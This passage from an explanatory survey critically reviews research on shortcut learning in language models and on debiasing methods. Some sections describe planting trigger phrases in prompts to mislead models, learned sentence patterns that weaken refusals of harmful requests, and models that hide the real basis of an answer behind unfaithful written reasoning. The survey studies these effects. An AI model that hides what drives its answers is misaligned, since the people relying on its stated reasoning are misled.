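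It is harder to tell whether the models relied on the pattern instead of the meaning. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral sentences, so that words like "located" wouldn't give the domain away, but as a result the meaning allows more than one answer. Paris, for example, has a fundamental association with both France and the Seine. In one case the model had to complete "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The expected answer was "London" and the model wrote "England", which also fits the meaning. The sentence was the one used for countries in training, and it was the only clue to what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

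Not all the antonym prompts reverse the meaning of the training sentence. The one for countries uses the phrase "to lack a superficial detachment with", which describes things that are connected. Others do reverse the meaning, such as one saying that two things rarely connect. The disfluent prompts test the part-of-speech pattern most directly because they preserve nothing else, and the models did badly on them in every case. The pattern alone was therefore not enough, and the models seem to have needed words that at least resembled those in the training sentence.

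### Could memorised entities explain the results?

A model might answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" simply because it has learned to associate Paris with France. Shaib and colleagues point out that a model that had only memorised pairs of names would do well with every kind of prompt in every domain. OLMo-2 did much worse when the pattern changed, so memorised pairs alone can't explain its results, though they may explain why it still got about 40% right.

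The evidence on finished models is much weaker. Shaib and colleagues used examples from FlanV2, a large collection of templated instructions. For each example, they tried the templates for several tasks. If the model answered correctly, they counted that template as belonging to the example's own domain, and if not, as belonging to another. They then changed the wording and compared the two groups. These are the results for judging the sentiment of tweets and for E-SNLI, a version of SNLI, with the own-domain score first:

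| Model | Tweets, synonym | Tweets, antonym | E-SNLI, synonym | E-SNLI, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 |

The way the groups were formed would produce a gap in almost any model. Suppose a model gets an example right with a clear template and wrong with a confusing one. Small changes of wording leave the first template clear and the second confusing, so the gap appears regardless of which patterns were in the training data. It shows that the model is sensitive to wording, which is a real weakness but a different one from relying on patterns learned in training.

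Shaib and colleagues take Llama-4-Maverick's nearly unchanged score on E-SNLI as a sign that it had memorised the entities, but this is doubtful. The answers in E-SNLI are "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", so the model would have had to memorise the labels of particular examples. It would then also do well with antonyms, where it scored only 0.53. The researchers had also left out every example that a model got right with all the templates, which would remove the best-memorised ones. Llama-4's results look at least as much like those of a model that understood the task, which would also score alike in both groups and lose accuracy when the instruction stopped making sense. Its results on the tweets follow no clear pattern. The scores are all close to multiples of a sixth or a ninth, so they may rest on very few prompts.

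On E-SNLI, GPT-4o scored 0.89 with both antonyms and random words, twice its score with synonyms. The scoring method may have contributed to this odd result. A program searched each reply for the right label, so a confused reply that mentioned all three labels would presumably have passed.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. Of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have been. Shaib and colleagues also report that learned links between sentence patterns and domains can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Song and colleagues noted in 2024 that little research had been done on shortcuts from instruction data. Shaib and colleagues make a good case that the problem can arise, but they don't show how common it is.

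### Clues planted in the prompt

The third source is the easiest to study, because the researcher writes the prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested GPT-2 and OPT, two older model families. They gave each model four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked favourable or unfavourable, and added a trigger to the examples with one of the labels. The trigger was a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to new reviews for which the other label was correct. A model that had learned to associate the trigger with the first label would misclassify these reviews.

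Accuracy fell on all four datasets. When the researchers put the trigger only in the examples, accuracy changed by at most 6.4 points and sometimes rose. When they put it only in the new reviews, accuracy changed by less than 4 points. The trigger itself therefore did little harm, and most of the loss came from the association. With eight examples in the prompt, putting the trigger in just one lowered accuracy more than putting it in four.

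Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts. Averaged over the four datasets, the OPT models lost this many percentage points:

| Model | Trigger word | Trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The largest model was the most sensitive to the trigger word, but sensitivity to the trigger sentence showed hardly any trend with size. On product reviews, the sentence lowered the largest model's score by 35 points and the others' by 49 to 59. The larger version of GPT-2 lost far more than the smaller one when the trigger was a word, but this is weak evidence for the claim. The smaller version performed at chance on the ordinary reviews, and a model that learns little from the examples won't learn a shortcut from them either.

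That may also explain the cases where a larger model does worse. Song and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from a prompt. The trigger and its label form such a link, which holds in all four examples. Nothing in the prompt marks the trigger as irrelevant, and a reader can tell that it is only by knowing what a film review is for.

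### Six shortcuts and four ways of prompting

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested models that people were using as chatbots at the time, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini-Pro and LLaMA2-Chat. Their test, Shortcut Suite, covers six shortcuts in NLI. Three are the rules from HANS. For the other three, the researchers altered ordinary MultiNLI pairs in ways meant to leave the label alone:

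- Negation: they added a truism such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis.
- Position: they added "and red is red" or a similar phrase five times, at various places.
- Style: they rewrote the premise in the English of the Bible.

GPT-4, asked directly and without examples, got 85.6% of the ordinary pairs right. On pairs where full word overlap is misleading, like the one about the doctor and the actor, it got 100%, compared with 16% for BERT. HANS had been public for years by then, so familiarity with the test may explain part of that score. But GPT-4 got only 73.5% right where the subsequence rule is misleading and 80% where the constituent rule is.

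GPT-4's accuracy fell by 31 points, to 54.3%, with the added negations. Yuan and colleagues report that it predicted "contradiction" more often, as one would expect from a model that associates "not" with that label. Some of the loss has another cause, because adding "and red is red", which contains no negation, lowered accuracy by 18 points. The comparison is rough, since the two tests add different amounts of text in different places, but strange sentences evidently lower accuracy even when they contain no clue to any label.

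Adding solved examples to the prompt often made the models do worse. When Yuan and colleagues added three random MultiNLI pairs, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the misleading overlap pairs fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, and LLaMA2-Chat-70B's fell from 40.7% to 3.6%. LLaMA2-Chat-70B got 100% right on the pairs where the hypothesis did follow from the premise. Because there were only three examples, some of the drop could be due to the kind of label bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

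Yuan and colleagues also report that larger LLaMA2 models rely more on shortcuts. In support of this, scores on the misleading overlap pairs with examples in the prompt fell from 75.3% for the 7B model to 48.5% for 13B and 3.6% for 70B. But without examples all three scored between 40% and 42%, and on the constituent rule the 70B model did best. The 7B model's high score is also weak evidence that it resists shortcuts, because it got only about 40% of the ordinary pairs right, when guessing would give 33%. GPT-4, by far the best model on ordinary pairs, was also the best on most of the misleading ones. The studies in this section give no good reason to think that size itself increases reliance on shortcuts, but several found that size didn't reduce it.

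### Does written reasoning help?

Models might use fewer shortcuts if they work through a problem before answering. In 2024, the usual way to get them to do this was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out its reasoning first. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but their figures support a weaker claim.

They point to LLaMA2-Chat-13B, which gained 40.9 points on pairs where the constituent rule is misleading. But one also has to look at the pairs where the rule gives the right answer:

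| Model | Follows, direct | Follows, with reasoning | Doesn't follow, direct | Doesn't follow, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 96.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 77.9% | 74.9% | 47.2% | 58.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.5% | 78.7% | 40.2% | 35.3% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 95.9% | 53.9% | 0.8% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 77.8% | 72.0% | 34.9% | 25.3% |

With reasoning, the 13B model went from predicting "entailment" for nearly every pair to something close to guessing, and its average accuracy over the two kinds of pair stayed at 48%. GPT-4 did improve overall, because its accuracy on the other pairs barely fell. Without examples in the prompt, reasoning raised 12 of the 24 such averages across the eight models and three HANS rules, and lowered the other 12.

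Reasoning helped more on the pairs with added negations, where seven of the eight models improved. GPT-4 gained 4 points on these pairs and lost 4 on ordinary ones, which narrowed the gap between the two from 31 points to 23. Reasoning also reversed much of the drop that solved examples had caused in LLaMA2-Chat-70B, raising its score on the misleading overlap pairs from 3.6% to 66.2%.

A shortcut can also appear in a model's written reasoning. When asked whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails that the professor recommended the bankers, Gemini-Pro answered yes, on the grounds that the two sentences were "syntactically identical". Yuan and colleagues found steps that contradicted each other in more than half of most models' explanations. However, they detected these contradictions with another natural language inference model, which may also rely on shortcuts.

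Even correct reasoning is no guarantee that the answer depends on it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this in very small models that they trained to do sums in two steps. One example is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so −1 becomes 96. To test whether the model uses the middle step, the researchers replace the 18 with a random number. If the answer changes to fit the new number, the model was following its written reasoning. If it stays at 96, the model worked out the answer from the original sum without using the middle step.

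Whether the models relied on the middle steps of their reasoning or on the original sum depended on errors that the researchers had put in the training data. When few of the middle steps were wrong, the models followed them. When 10% of the middle steps but only 1% of the original sums were wrong, the models first followed the middle step, which gave about 90% right answers, and later switched to the original sum, which gave about 99%. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute the early preference to simplicity, because the middle step leaves only one operation to do. Other models treat features of the input in much the same way, relying first on the easy ones and later on those that predict best.

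The same study also tests whether shortcuts make a model more likely to skip steps. Here the sums took the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, with numbers from 0 to 37, and the shortcut cases were those where c is 0, 2 or 19. If c is 0, for instance, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are. When the researchers replaced d with a random number, the model kept its answer more often in the shortcut cases than in general. They conclude that shortcuts encourage skipping steps.

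The arithmetic alone would produce that difference. If c is 0, changing d can't change the answer. A random d leaves the answer the same half the time if c is 19, and one time in 19 if c is 2. If the three values are equally common, a model that never skips a step would keep its answer in about 52% of the shortcut cases, compared with about 8% of all cases. The paper's other measures have the same flaw, so this part of the study provides no evidence that shortcuts make models skip steps. The experiment with errors isn't affected, because there changing the middle step always changes the answer.

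Earlier work that Wang, Alazali and Zhong cite provides better evidence for the worry. When a prompt mentioned that a famous professor favoured option C, models tended to choose C and then justify the choice without mentioning the professor.

Reasoning models, trained to reason at length before answering, may behave differently from a 2024 chatbot that is only asked to think step by step. Shaib and colleagues didn't test any, and Wang, Alazali and Zhong leave the reinforcement learning that usually produces them to future work. The experiment with Claude in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* is encouraging. Reasoning closed most of the gap between sentences with plausible and implausible meanings, and a preference for plausible meanings is close to McKenna and colleagues' attestation bias. But the experiment covers one bias in a model from 2025, and none of the studies in this section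 tests how the frontier reasoning models of 2026 respond to a planted trigger, a sentence pattern from the wrong domain or a familiar conclusion that doesn't follow.

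## Debiasing methods and what they change

Debiasing methods change the training data, the training procedure or the model's internal representations. Researchers usually call a method successful if it raises accuracy on a challenge set such as HANS without lowering accuracy much on ordinary tests. Many methods meet this standard, at least on fine-tuned models like BERT, for which researchers designed most of them. It's less clear that they do so by reducing the model's reliance on the spurious feature.

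### Changing the data

Resampling is the simplest approach. Mikula and colleagues, who used it as a baseline in question answering, split the training questions by a suspected feature, such as whether the answer is close to the question's words, and repeated questions from the smaller group until the groups were the same size. This requires someone to know the feature and write a program to compute it. Resampling also adds no new examples, and Serrano and colleagues suspected the same weakness in their reweighting of SNLI.

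Filtering discards training examples. AFLite uses a model's predictions to choose which ones to discard, so nobody has to specify a spurious feature. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) lists a HANS score of 59.6% for a RoBERTa-large model trained on SNLI filtered this way. The paper's own RoBERTa-base, a smaller model, scored 65.3% after training on the unfiltered data. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different papers, but it offers little evidence that the filter helps.

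Another option is to add edited examples to the training data. Kaushik and colleagues, for example, had workers rewrite film reviews to reverse their sentiment. If the training set contains both versions of each review, the words the workers left unchanged occur equally often in positive and negative reviews. This method doesn't require knowing the spurious feature beforehand, but the editing takes a lot of work, and the editors' own habits enter the data.

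Wu and colleagues replaced the editors with a language model:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. An NLI model trained on the original data threw out generated pairs if it wasn't confident of the label.
3. A filter admitted the remaining pairs in batches. Before each batch, it used the z-test from *Competency Problems* to find the features most strongly associated with each label so far, and it rejected new pairs that would strengthen those associations. The features were words, two-word sequences, length, word overlap and the guesses of a hypothesis-only model.

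GPT-2 had picked up SNLI's habits so thoroughly that the filter rejected about 85% of its pairs. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it further to avoid the words that had caused rejections. They then trained BERT on several mixtures of old and new data. In this table, the SNLI columns are for models trained on versions of SNLI, and the other two are for models trained on versions of MultiNLI:

| Training data | SNLI | Hard SNLI | MultiNLI | HANS |
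|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 80.3% | 83.9% | 54.4% |
| Original plus filtered new pairs | 90.7% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 62.6% |
| Filtered original plus filtered new pairs | 88.1% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 67.7% |

Both new versions of MultiNLI are about twice the size of the original, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. The two are almost the same size, though, and the one that contains the filtered original scored 5 points higher on HANS. This suggests the filtering itself helps, but scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

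The gains were smaller for larger models. Averaged over five tests, they were 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base, 1.2 for RoBERTa-large and 1.1 for ALBERT-xxlarge.

The second step of the procedure may reject the pairs that are most useful to add, those that go against the shortcut, because a model trained on the biased data is likely to be least confident about them. Wu and colleagues found that the rejected pairs generally had bad grammar or wrong labels, but some may have been good counterexamples.

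### Product of experts

Product of experts leaves the data alone and changes what the model learns from it. The developer first trains a bias model, a deliberately weak model that predicts from the spurious feature, such as a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. The main model then trains alongside it. For each training example, the method adds the two models' log-probabilities and rescales the result into probabilities:

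p(y) = softmax(log p_bias(y) + log p_main(y)).

One debiasing method multiplies the main model's probability for each label by a bias model's and computes the loss from the combined prediction. In the simplest version, training updates only the main model's weights, and the developer discards the bias model afterwards.

Suppose there are two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. The bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.9. The main model has just started training and gives each label 0.5. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.45 for entailment and 0.05 for non-entailment, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1.

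With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the main model's score for the correct label has a size of 1 minus the predicted probability of that label. The gradient determines how strongly the example changes the model:

| | Bias model right | Bias model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of experts | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An example that breaks the overlap rule therefore counts nine times as much as one that follows it. If nine in ten high-overlap pairs are entailments, the nine push the main model towards entailment with a combined strength of 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the exception pushes it the other way with the same strength. The pushes cancel, so they don't train the main model to predict entailment from overlap. In ordinary training, the push towards entailment would be 4.5 and the push against it 0.5. The main model can still learn about word order, because word order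 distinguishes the exception from the other nine.

The cancellation depends on the bias model's confidence matching how often overlap is right. If it assigned entailment a probability of 0.99 when overlap was right only 90% of the time, the nine ordinary pairs would together contribute 0.09 and the exception 0.99, and the main model would start learning that overlap indicates non-entailment. If it assigned 0.6, most of the push towards the shortcut would remain.

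### Adjusting the correction

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced a variant called learned-mixin, which learns how much weight to give the bias model on each example. It multiplies log p_bias by a number g(x). When g = 1, the method is the ordinary product of experts. In the example above, g = 2 would change the bias model's 0.9 to 0.99, and g = 0 would change it to 0.5, so the bias model would have no influence.

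Training could then drive g to 0 and let the main model learn the shortcut. To prevent this, the paper adds a penalty proportional to the entropy of the reweighted bias prediction. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For two labels it is 1 bit at 50:50 and 0.47 bits at 90:10, so the penalty favours a larger g. The right weight for the penalty varies. Mikula and colleagues settled on 0.4, whereas the method's inventors reported 2.0 for one question-answering test.

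Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, compared product of experts with two other methods that use a bias model. Debiased focal loss multiplies the main model's ordinary loss on each example by

(1 − p_bias)^γ,

where p_bias is the bias model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 1, the pushes in the example are 0.05 when the bias model is right and 0.45 when it is wrong, and nine against one cancel again. With γ = 2, they are 0.005 and 0.405, so the single exception outweighs the other nine. A model that could see only overlap would end up giving entailment a probability of 0.1. A high γ can therefore replace a shortcut with its opposite.

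Confidence regularisation starts with a teacher, a model trained in the ordinary way. The method makes the teacher's predictions less certain wherever the bias model is confident of the right answer, then trains a new model to imitate the adjusted predictions. For example, if the teacher gives entailment a probability of 95% on a high-overlap pair, the new model might learn to give it 60%. The aim is for the new model to give the same answers as the teacher, but with less confidence when a shortcut would have been enough.

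### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) needs no bias model. The developer divides the training examples into groups, and training minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Suppose 98 pairs follow the overlap rule, with an average loss of 0.1, and two break it, with an average loss of 3. The average over all 100 is only 0.16, so fitting the exceptions does little to reduce the loss in ordinary training. Group DRO reduces the loss on the two exceptions until another group has a higher loss.

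The method requires a group label for every training example. Mikula and colleagues note that their measure of prediction bias is closely related and could quantify the risk for each group. The method has little effect if the model memorises the exceptions, as in the example with the waiter's name, because the loss on every training group is then low.

### Masking influential words

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, penalise a model if its prediction depends too heavily on a few words. They first train an ordinary BERT and use the gradients of its prediction to estimate how much each word contributes to the correct label. They treat the three most influential words in each example as possible shortcuts.

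Some of these words will be legitimate, such as "excellent" in a film review. Li and colleagues therefore train a small classifier on the three words alone. The more lopsided its predicted probabilities, the more likely the method is to mask the words, or hide them from the model. The final model receives each example with and without the masks, and its loss includes the divergence between the two predictions, which measures how much they differ.

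A lopsided prediction doesn't show that the words are shortcuts, because a relevant word like "excellent" would produce one too. On MultiNLI the small classifier got 97% right, which is suspiciously high given that BERT gets 84.5% from the whole sentences. Li and colleagues had used the correct labels to pick the words, and they tested the classifier on examples from MultiNLI's training set, which BERT had already learned. Either choice could have inflated the score.

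DBR raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6%, while its ordinary MultiNLI score stayed at 84.5%. In Li and colleagues' own results, one rival method scored 68.7% on HANS and another tied with DBR, although they say DBR outperformed every other method. Those two rivals scored only about 81% to 82% on MultiNLI, so DBR's advantage is that it preserves ordinary accuracy. On PAWS, a test of whether sentences with similar words mean the same thing, DBR raised accuracy from 33.5% to 41.8%. A simple reweighting method reached 57.4% but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by nearly 6 points.

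Such rankings are unreliable because the scores come from different papers with different starting points. Ordinary BERT scored 62.4% on HANS in Li and colleagues' paper and 54.4% in Wu and colleagues' paper, and this gap is larger than the difference DBR made. The reported effect of debiasing on MultiNLI accuracy varies too. Li and colleagues list an accuracy of 80.7% for product of experts, while Wu and colleagues got 84.4% with it, slightly more than with ordinary training.

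### What the developer must know beforehand

Other methods edit the model's representation of an example, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the answer. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to detect the spurious feature in those numbers. It then removes the direction that the classifier used, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats this many times. For example, if the representation had two numbers and overlap could be detected only from the first, one round would set the first number to zero for every example. To train the classifiers, the developer needs to know which examples have the feature.

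The methods need quite different information:

| Method | What it changes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Data | The feature and a program that computes it |
| Filtering by z-test | Data | A list of features that shouldn't predict the label |
| Adding edited examples | Data | People to edit them, but not the feature |
| Group DRO | Training | A group label for every example |
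| Product of experts, learned-mixin, focal loss or confidence regularisation with a purpose-built bias model | Training | The feature |
| The same methods with a generic weak model | Training | Only the assumption that a weak model will find the shortcut |
| DBR | Training | Only the assumption that the most influential words are often shortcuts |
| INLP | Representations | A label for each example that says whether it has the feature |

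The weak models in Mendelson and Belinkov's study were TinyBERT, a very small relative of BERT, and an ordinary BERT trained on a small part of the data. A weak model may also learn easy examples for good reasons, and the main model will then learn less from those too. Still, on the HANS pairs where overlap is misleading, focal loss raised accuracy from ordinary BERT's 39% to 67% with a bias model built to detect overlap, and to 74% with TinyBERT.

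Those figures cover only pairs for which the right answer is non-entailment, so a model that had learned the opposite shortcut, or that predicted non-entailment too often, would also score well. Scores for the whole of HANS are a better guide, since half of its pairs are entailments. Wu and colleagues list published scores of 66.3% for product of experts and 69.3% for focal loss, compared with 54.4% for their ordinary BERT, so these methods do more than replace entailment answers with non-entailment ones.

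### Features the model needs

Joshi and colleagues tested whether debiasing works equally well on irrelevant features, which never affect the correct label, and on necessary ones, whose removal often changes it. To create an irrelevant feature, they added two exclamation marks to the end of a quarter of MultiNLI's hypotheses, 90% of them in examples labelled neutral. Their necessary feature was word overlap.

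They first balanced the data so that the labels were equally common with and without each feature. Then they trained RoBERTa-large either only on examples with the feature or only on examples without it, and tested it on both groups. The choice of training group made little difference for exclamation marks but a large difference for overlap. A model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in the training data.

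Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the different knowledge the two groups require. Inferring "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week" requires knowing that "whole" and "entire" mean the same. Inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires some knowledge of geography. Balancing can remove the correlation between overlap and entailment, but it doesn't supply that geographical knowledge. The researchers recommend adding more examples of the rarer patterns or using larger models.

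The experiment is harsher than balancing in practice, where the training set would normally contain both groups. It shows that a model can fail on one group even without a misleading correlation, but not how large the gap would be after training on both.

They also used INLP to remove each feature from RoBERTa-large's representations. After about 300 rounds, a linear classifier was much worse at detecting overlap. At around the same point, the model's accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs that aren't entailments, which are the pairs that debiasing should help most. Removing the exclamation-mark feature did little harm.

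The example of the doctor and the actor illustrates why removing overlap does harm. A model has to detect that the words match and then determine who paid whom. If it can't represent the match, it has lost part of the information it needs for the comparison.

### Debiased models that encode more of the bias

Mendelson and Belinkov found that BERT models debiased to stop relying on word overlap represent it more clearly than ordinary BERT models do. They trained a probe, a simple classifier used to find out what information representations contain, on the representations of both kinds of model. The probe was trained to predict whether a premise contained all the words of its hypothesis.

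To measure how easily the probe could do this, they used description length, as Shinoda and colleagues did, and converted it into a compression score:

compression = bits needed without the representations / bits needed with them.

The probe's training set had 18,542 MultiNLI pairs, half of them with full overlap, so sending the answers without any help takes 18,542 bits. A compression of 3.2 means that the representations reduce this to about 5,800 bits, and a compression of 4.8 means about 3,900. These are some of the results, with each model's accuracy on HANS pairs where overlap is misleading:

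| Model | Compression | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 39% |
| Product of experts, bias model built for overlap | 4.0 | 65% |
| Confidence regularisation, BERT trained on a subset as bias model | 4.6 | 53% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT as bias model | 4.8 | 75% |

All the debiased models trained on MultiNLI had higher compression than the model trained without debiasing. Raising γ from 1 to 4 in focal loss, which strengthens the debiasing, also raised compression. This is good evidence that the debiasing itself caused the increase. The probes found hardly any increase in other linguistic information, such as tense or whether the subject is singular.

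There were exceptions. On SNLI, two of the debiased models encoded overlap less accessibly than the ordinary model but still did better on HANS. For negation on MultiNLI, compression rose only slightly, and some of the models did no better on the hard test questions.

Mendelson and Belinkov also claim that the more successful a debiasing method is, the more accessible it makes the bias. They calculated the correlation between the two in seven combinations of feature and dataset. It was positive in six, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and −0.26 for negation on MultiNLI. Each figure comes from only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level by a standard two-sided test. The claim that more successful methods make the bias more accessible is therefore much less well supported than the finding that debiasing doesn't remove the bias.

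Joshi and colleagues' distinction makes the result less surprising. To interpret "not good" correctly, a model has to represent how the two words combine, and a probe can detect "not" from that representation. The same should hold for overlap, so finding it in a debiased model's representations does not show that debiasing failed. An irrelevant feature does not combine usefully with others in this way, so a model does not need to represent it once it stops predicting the label.

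They tested this on artificial sequences of ten numbers. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two numbers were identical, so the presence of a 2 was irrelevant. In the other, a 2 reversed the label, so the model needed to detect it. As the correlation between the 2 and the label weakened, the presence of a 2 became harder to extract from the model's representations in the first task. In the second task, it remained easy to extract even when the 2 alone didn't predict the label at all.

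The results on MultiNLI are less tidy. These are the compression scores for RoBERTa-large:

| Training | Overlap (necessary) | Exclamation marks (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced by discarding examples | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the irrelevant feature becomes harder to extract after debiasing. This clearly happened when they balanced the data, but product of experts had a small effect, and with focal loss the feature became slightly easier to extract.

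Their account also explains only why a necessary feature stays in the representations, not why it becomes easier to find. Balancing barely changed the score for overlap, while the two methods with a bias model raised it, possibly because they treat examples differently depending on the feature. Confidence regularisation is the clearest case, because a model must detect high overlap to lower its confidence on high-overlap pairs. Neither study tests this explanation.

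### Better scores with a larger gap

Mikula and colleagues measured how well debiased models did on other datasets and how much they relied on particular features. They trained BERT-base on SQuAD with resampling, learned-mixin or confidence regularisation, then tested it on three other question-answering datasets. Average F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one, fell by 0.45 points with resampling and 5.31 with learned-mixin, and rose by 2.33 with confidence regularisation.

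Each average covers six features, which the researchers addressed one at a time. Averaging their figures for each dataset separately gives a different picture:

| Test | Resampling | Learned-mixin | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | −0.5 | −13.9 | +5.9 |
| TriviaQA | −0.8 | −1.9 | +1.3 |

Most of the differences between methods come from NaturalQuestions. On AdversarialQA, no method made any difference on average.

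Changes in prediction bias, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard groups of questions, didn't match changes in scores on the other datasets. Learned-mixin reduced the gap most on average but scored worst on those datasets. Resampling was the only method that reduced the gap for every feature. When Mikula and colleagues used confidence regularisation against word distance, the average F1 score rose by 2.8 points, but the gap for word distance widened by 1.1. When they used it against the number of words that the question shares with the passage, the score rose by 1.5 and the gap widened by 0.9.

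Reducing one gap also tended to widen others. Where each method worked best, the other gaps grew by an average of 0.6 points with learned-mixin, 0.38 with resampling and 0.31 with confidence regularisation.

Mikula and colleagues suggest that the higher scores may come from spurious features that the datasets share, but this doesn't explain the word-distance case very well. The model trained on TriviaQA had the largest gap for word distance, so this shortcut ought to help on TriviaQA at least as much as on the other datasets. Yet the debiased model's score fell by 0.5 on TriviaQA, while it rose by 7.5 on NaturalQuestions and by 1.4 on AdversarialQA, where the shortcut should be least useful.

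The gains may have other causes. Confidence regularisation trains a new model to imitate a teacher's probabilities, which could improve its answers regardless of the bias model. Mikula and colleagues didn't train a second model to imitate the unmodified teacher, which would have tested this. They also trained their debiased models for longer. Confidence regularisation took 20,000 to 30,000 steps and learned-mixin took 60,000 to 100,000, while ordinary fine-tuning finished within 10,000.

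They also used AdversarialQA, one of the three test datasets, to choose some of the settings. They chose these settings for word distance and reused them for the other features, and both methods got their best average scores on word distance. They trained each model only once, so a change of 1.1 points in the gap may be due to chance.

Learned-mixin's losses may be partly due to the bias models used in this study. These BERT models, trained from scratch on the easier group of questions, often gave their answers a probability close to 1. When a bias model is that confident and correct, the main model learns almost nothing from the example. Mikula and colleagues capped the probabilities to reduce this problem, but their appendix gives two different values for the cap, 0.2 and 0.8. The original method used a much less confident bias model based on matching words.

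The results are therefore good evidence that a higher out-of-distribution score doesn't prove that a model relies less on spurious features, but weaker evidence that shared biases caused the improvement.

### Steering a large language model

Retraining a general-purpose model to remove one shortcut is expensive, and the developer may not know which shortcut to look for. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) instead correct a model's answers as it produces them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed that a patient had each of 16 diseases whose diagnosis shouldn't depend on gender. Changing a single gender word changed the answer in 25% of cases overall, and in 53.5% for hypertension.

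Their method reads the model's hidden layers but alters only the scores for the possible answers. At each layer, it calculates how far "Yes" is ahead of "No". It then compares an early layer, where the model first seems to commit itself, with the last one:

- If both layers favour the same answer and the lead has grown by more than a set amount, the method adds to that answer's score.
- If both favour "Yes" but the lead has grown less than that, it pushes towards "No".
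- Otherwise it leaves the answer alone.

Suppose "Yes" leads by 2 at the early layer and by 1.5 at the last. At the strength Sakib and colleagues used for Llama, the method subtracts 2 from the final lead, so "No" wins by 0.5. Reinforcing an answer can also correct errors, because the model's written answer sometimes differs from the one its layers favour. Like contextual calibration, the method shifts the scores of the answer words, but it calculates the shift separately for each document.

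The developer doesn't need to know which feature is spurious or supply edited examples. But the task must have a fixed set of answers, and someone has to choose the strength of the correction for each model and dataset.

Sakib and colleagues compared the method with three prompts and with two steering methods, CAA and FairSteer, which change the model's internal activations. Those two need pairs of examples for training, so the researchers tested them on only about 70% of the documents:

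| Method | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-guided steering | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |
| Prompt to use only clinical findings | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Prompt to be objective | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |
| CAA (70% of documents) | 2.0% | 0.3% | +3 |
| FairSteer (70% of documents) | 11.0% | 1.5% | +19 |

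On the same 70% of documents, trajectory-guided steering gained 146 right answers. With about 17,000 answers in all, a gain of 201 is real but small, at just over one percentage point. The very poor result for step-by-step reasoning may be partly due to format, because the researchers counted replies without a recognisable answer as wrong.

They also checked whether the method specifically reduces reliance on gender. It corrected 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender word changed, but only 4.9% of those that remained. The first kind is unlikely to be easier to correct in general, because pushing every wrong answer towards the right one by the same amount corrected the two kinds at similar rates, 13.7% and 14.8%.

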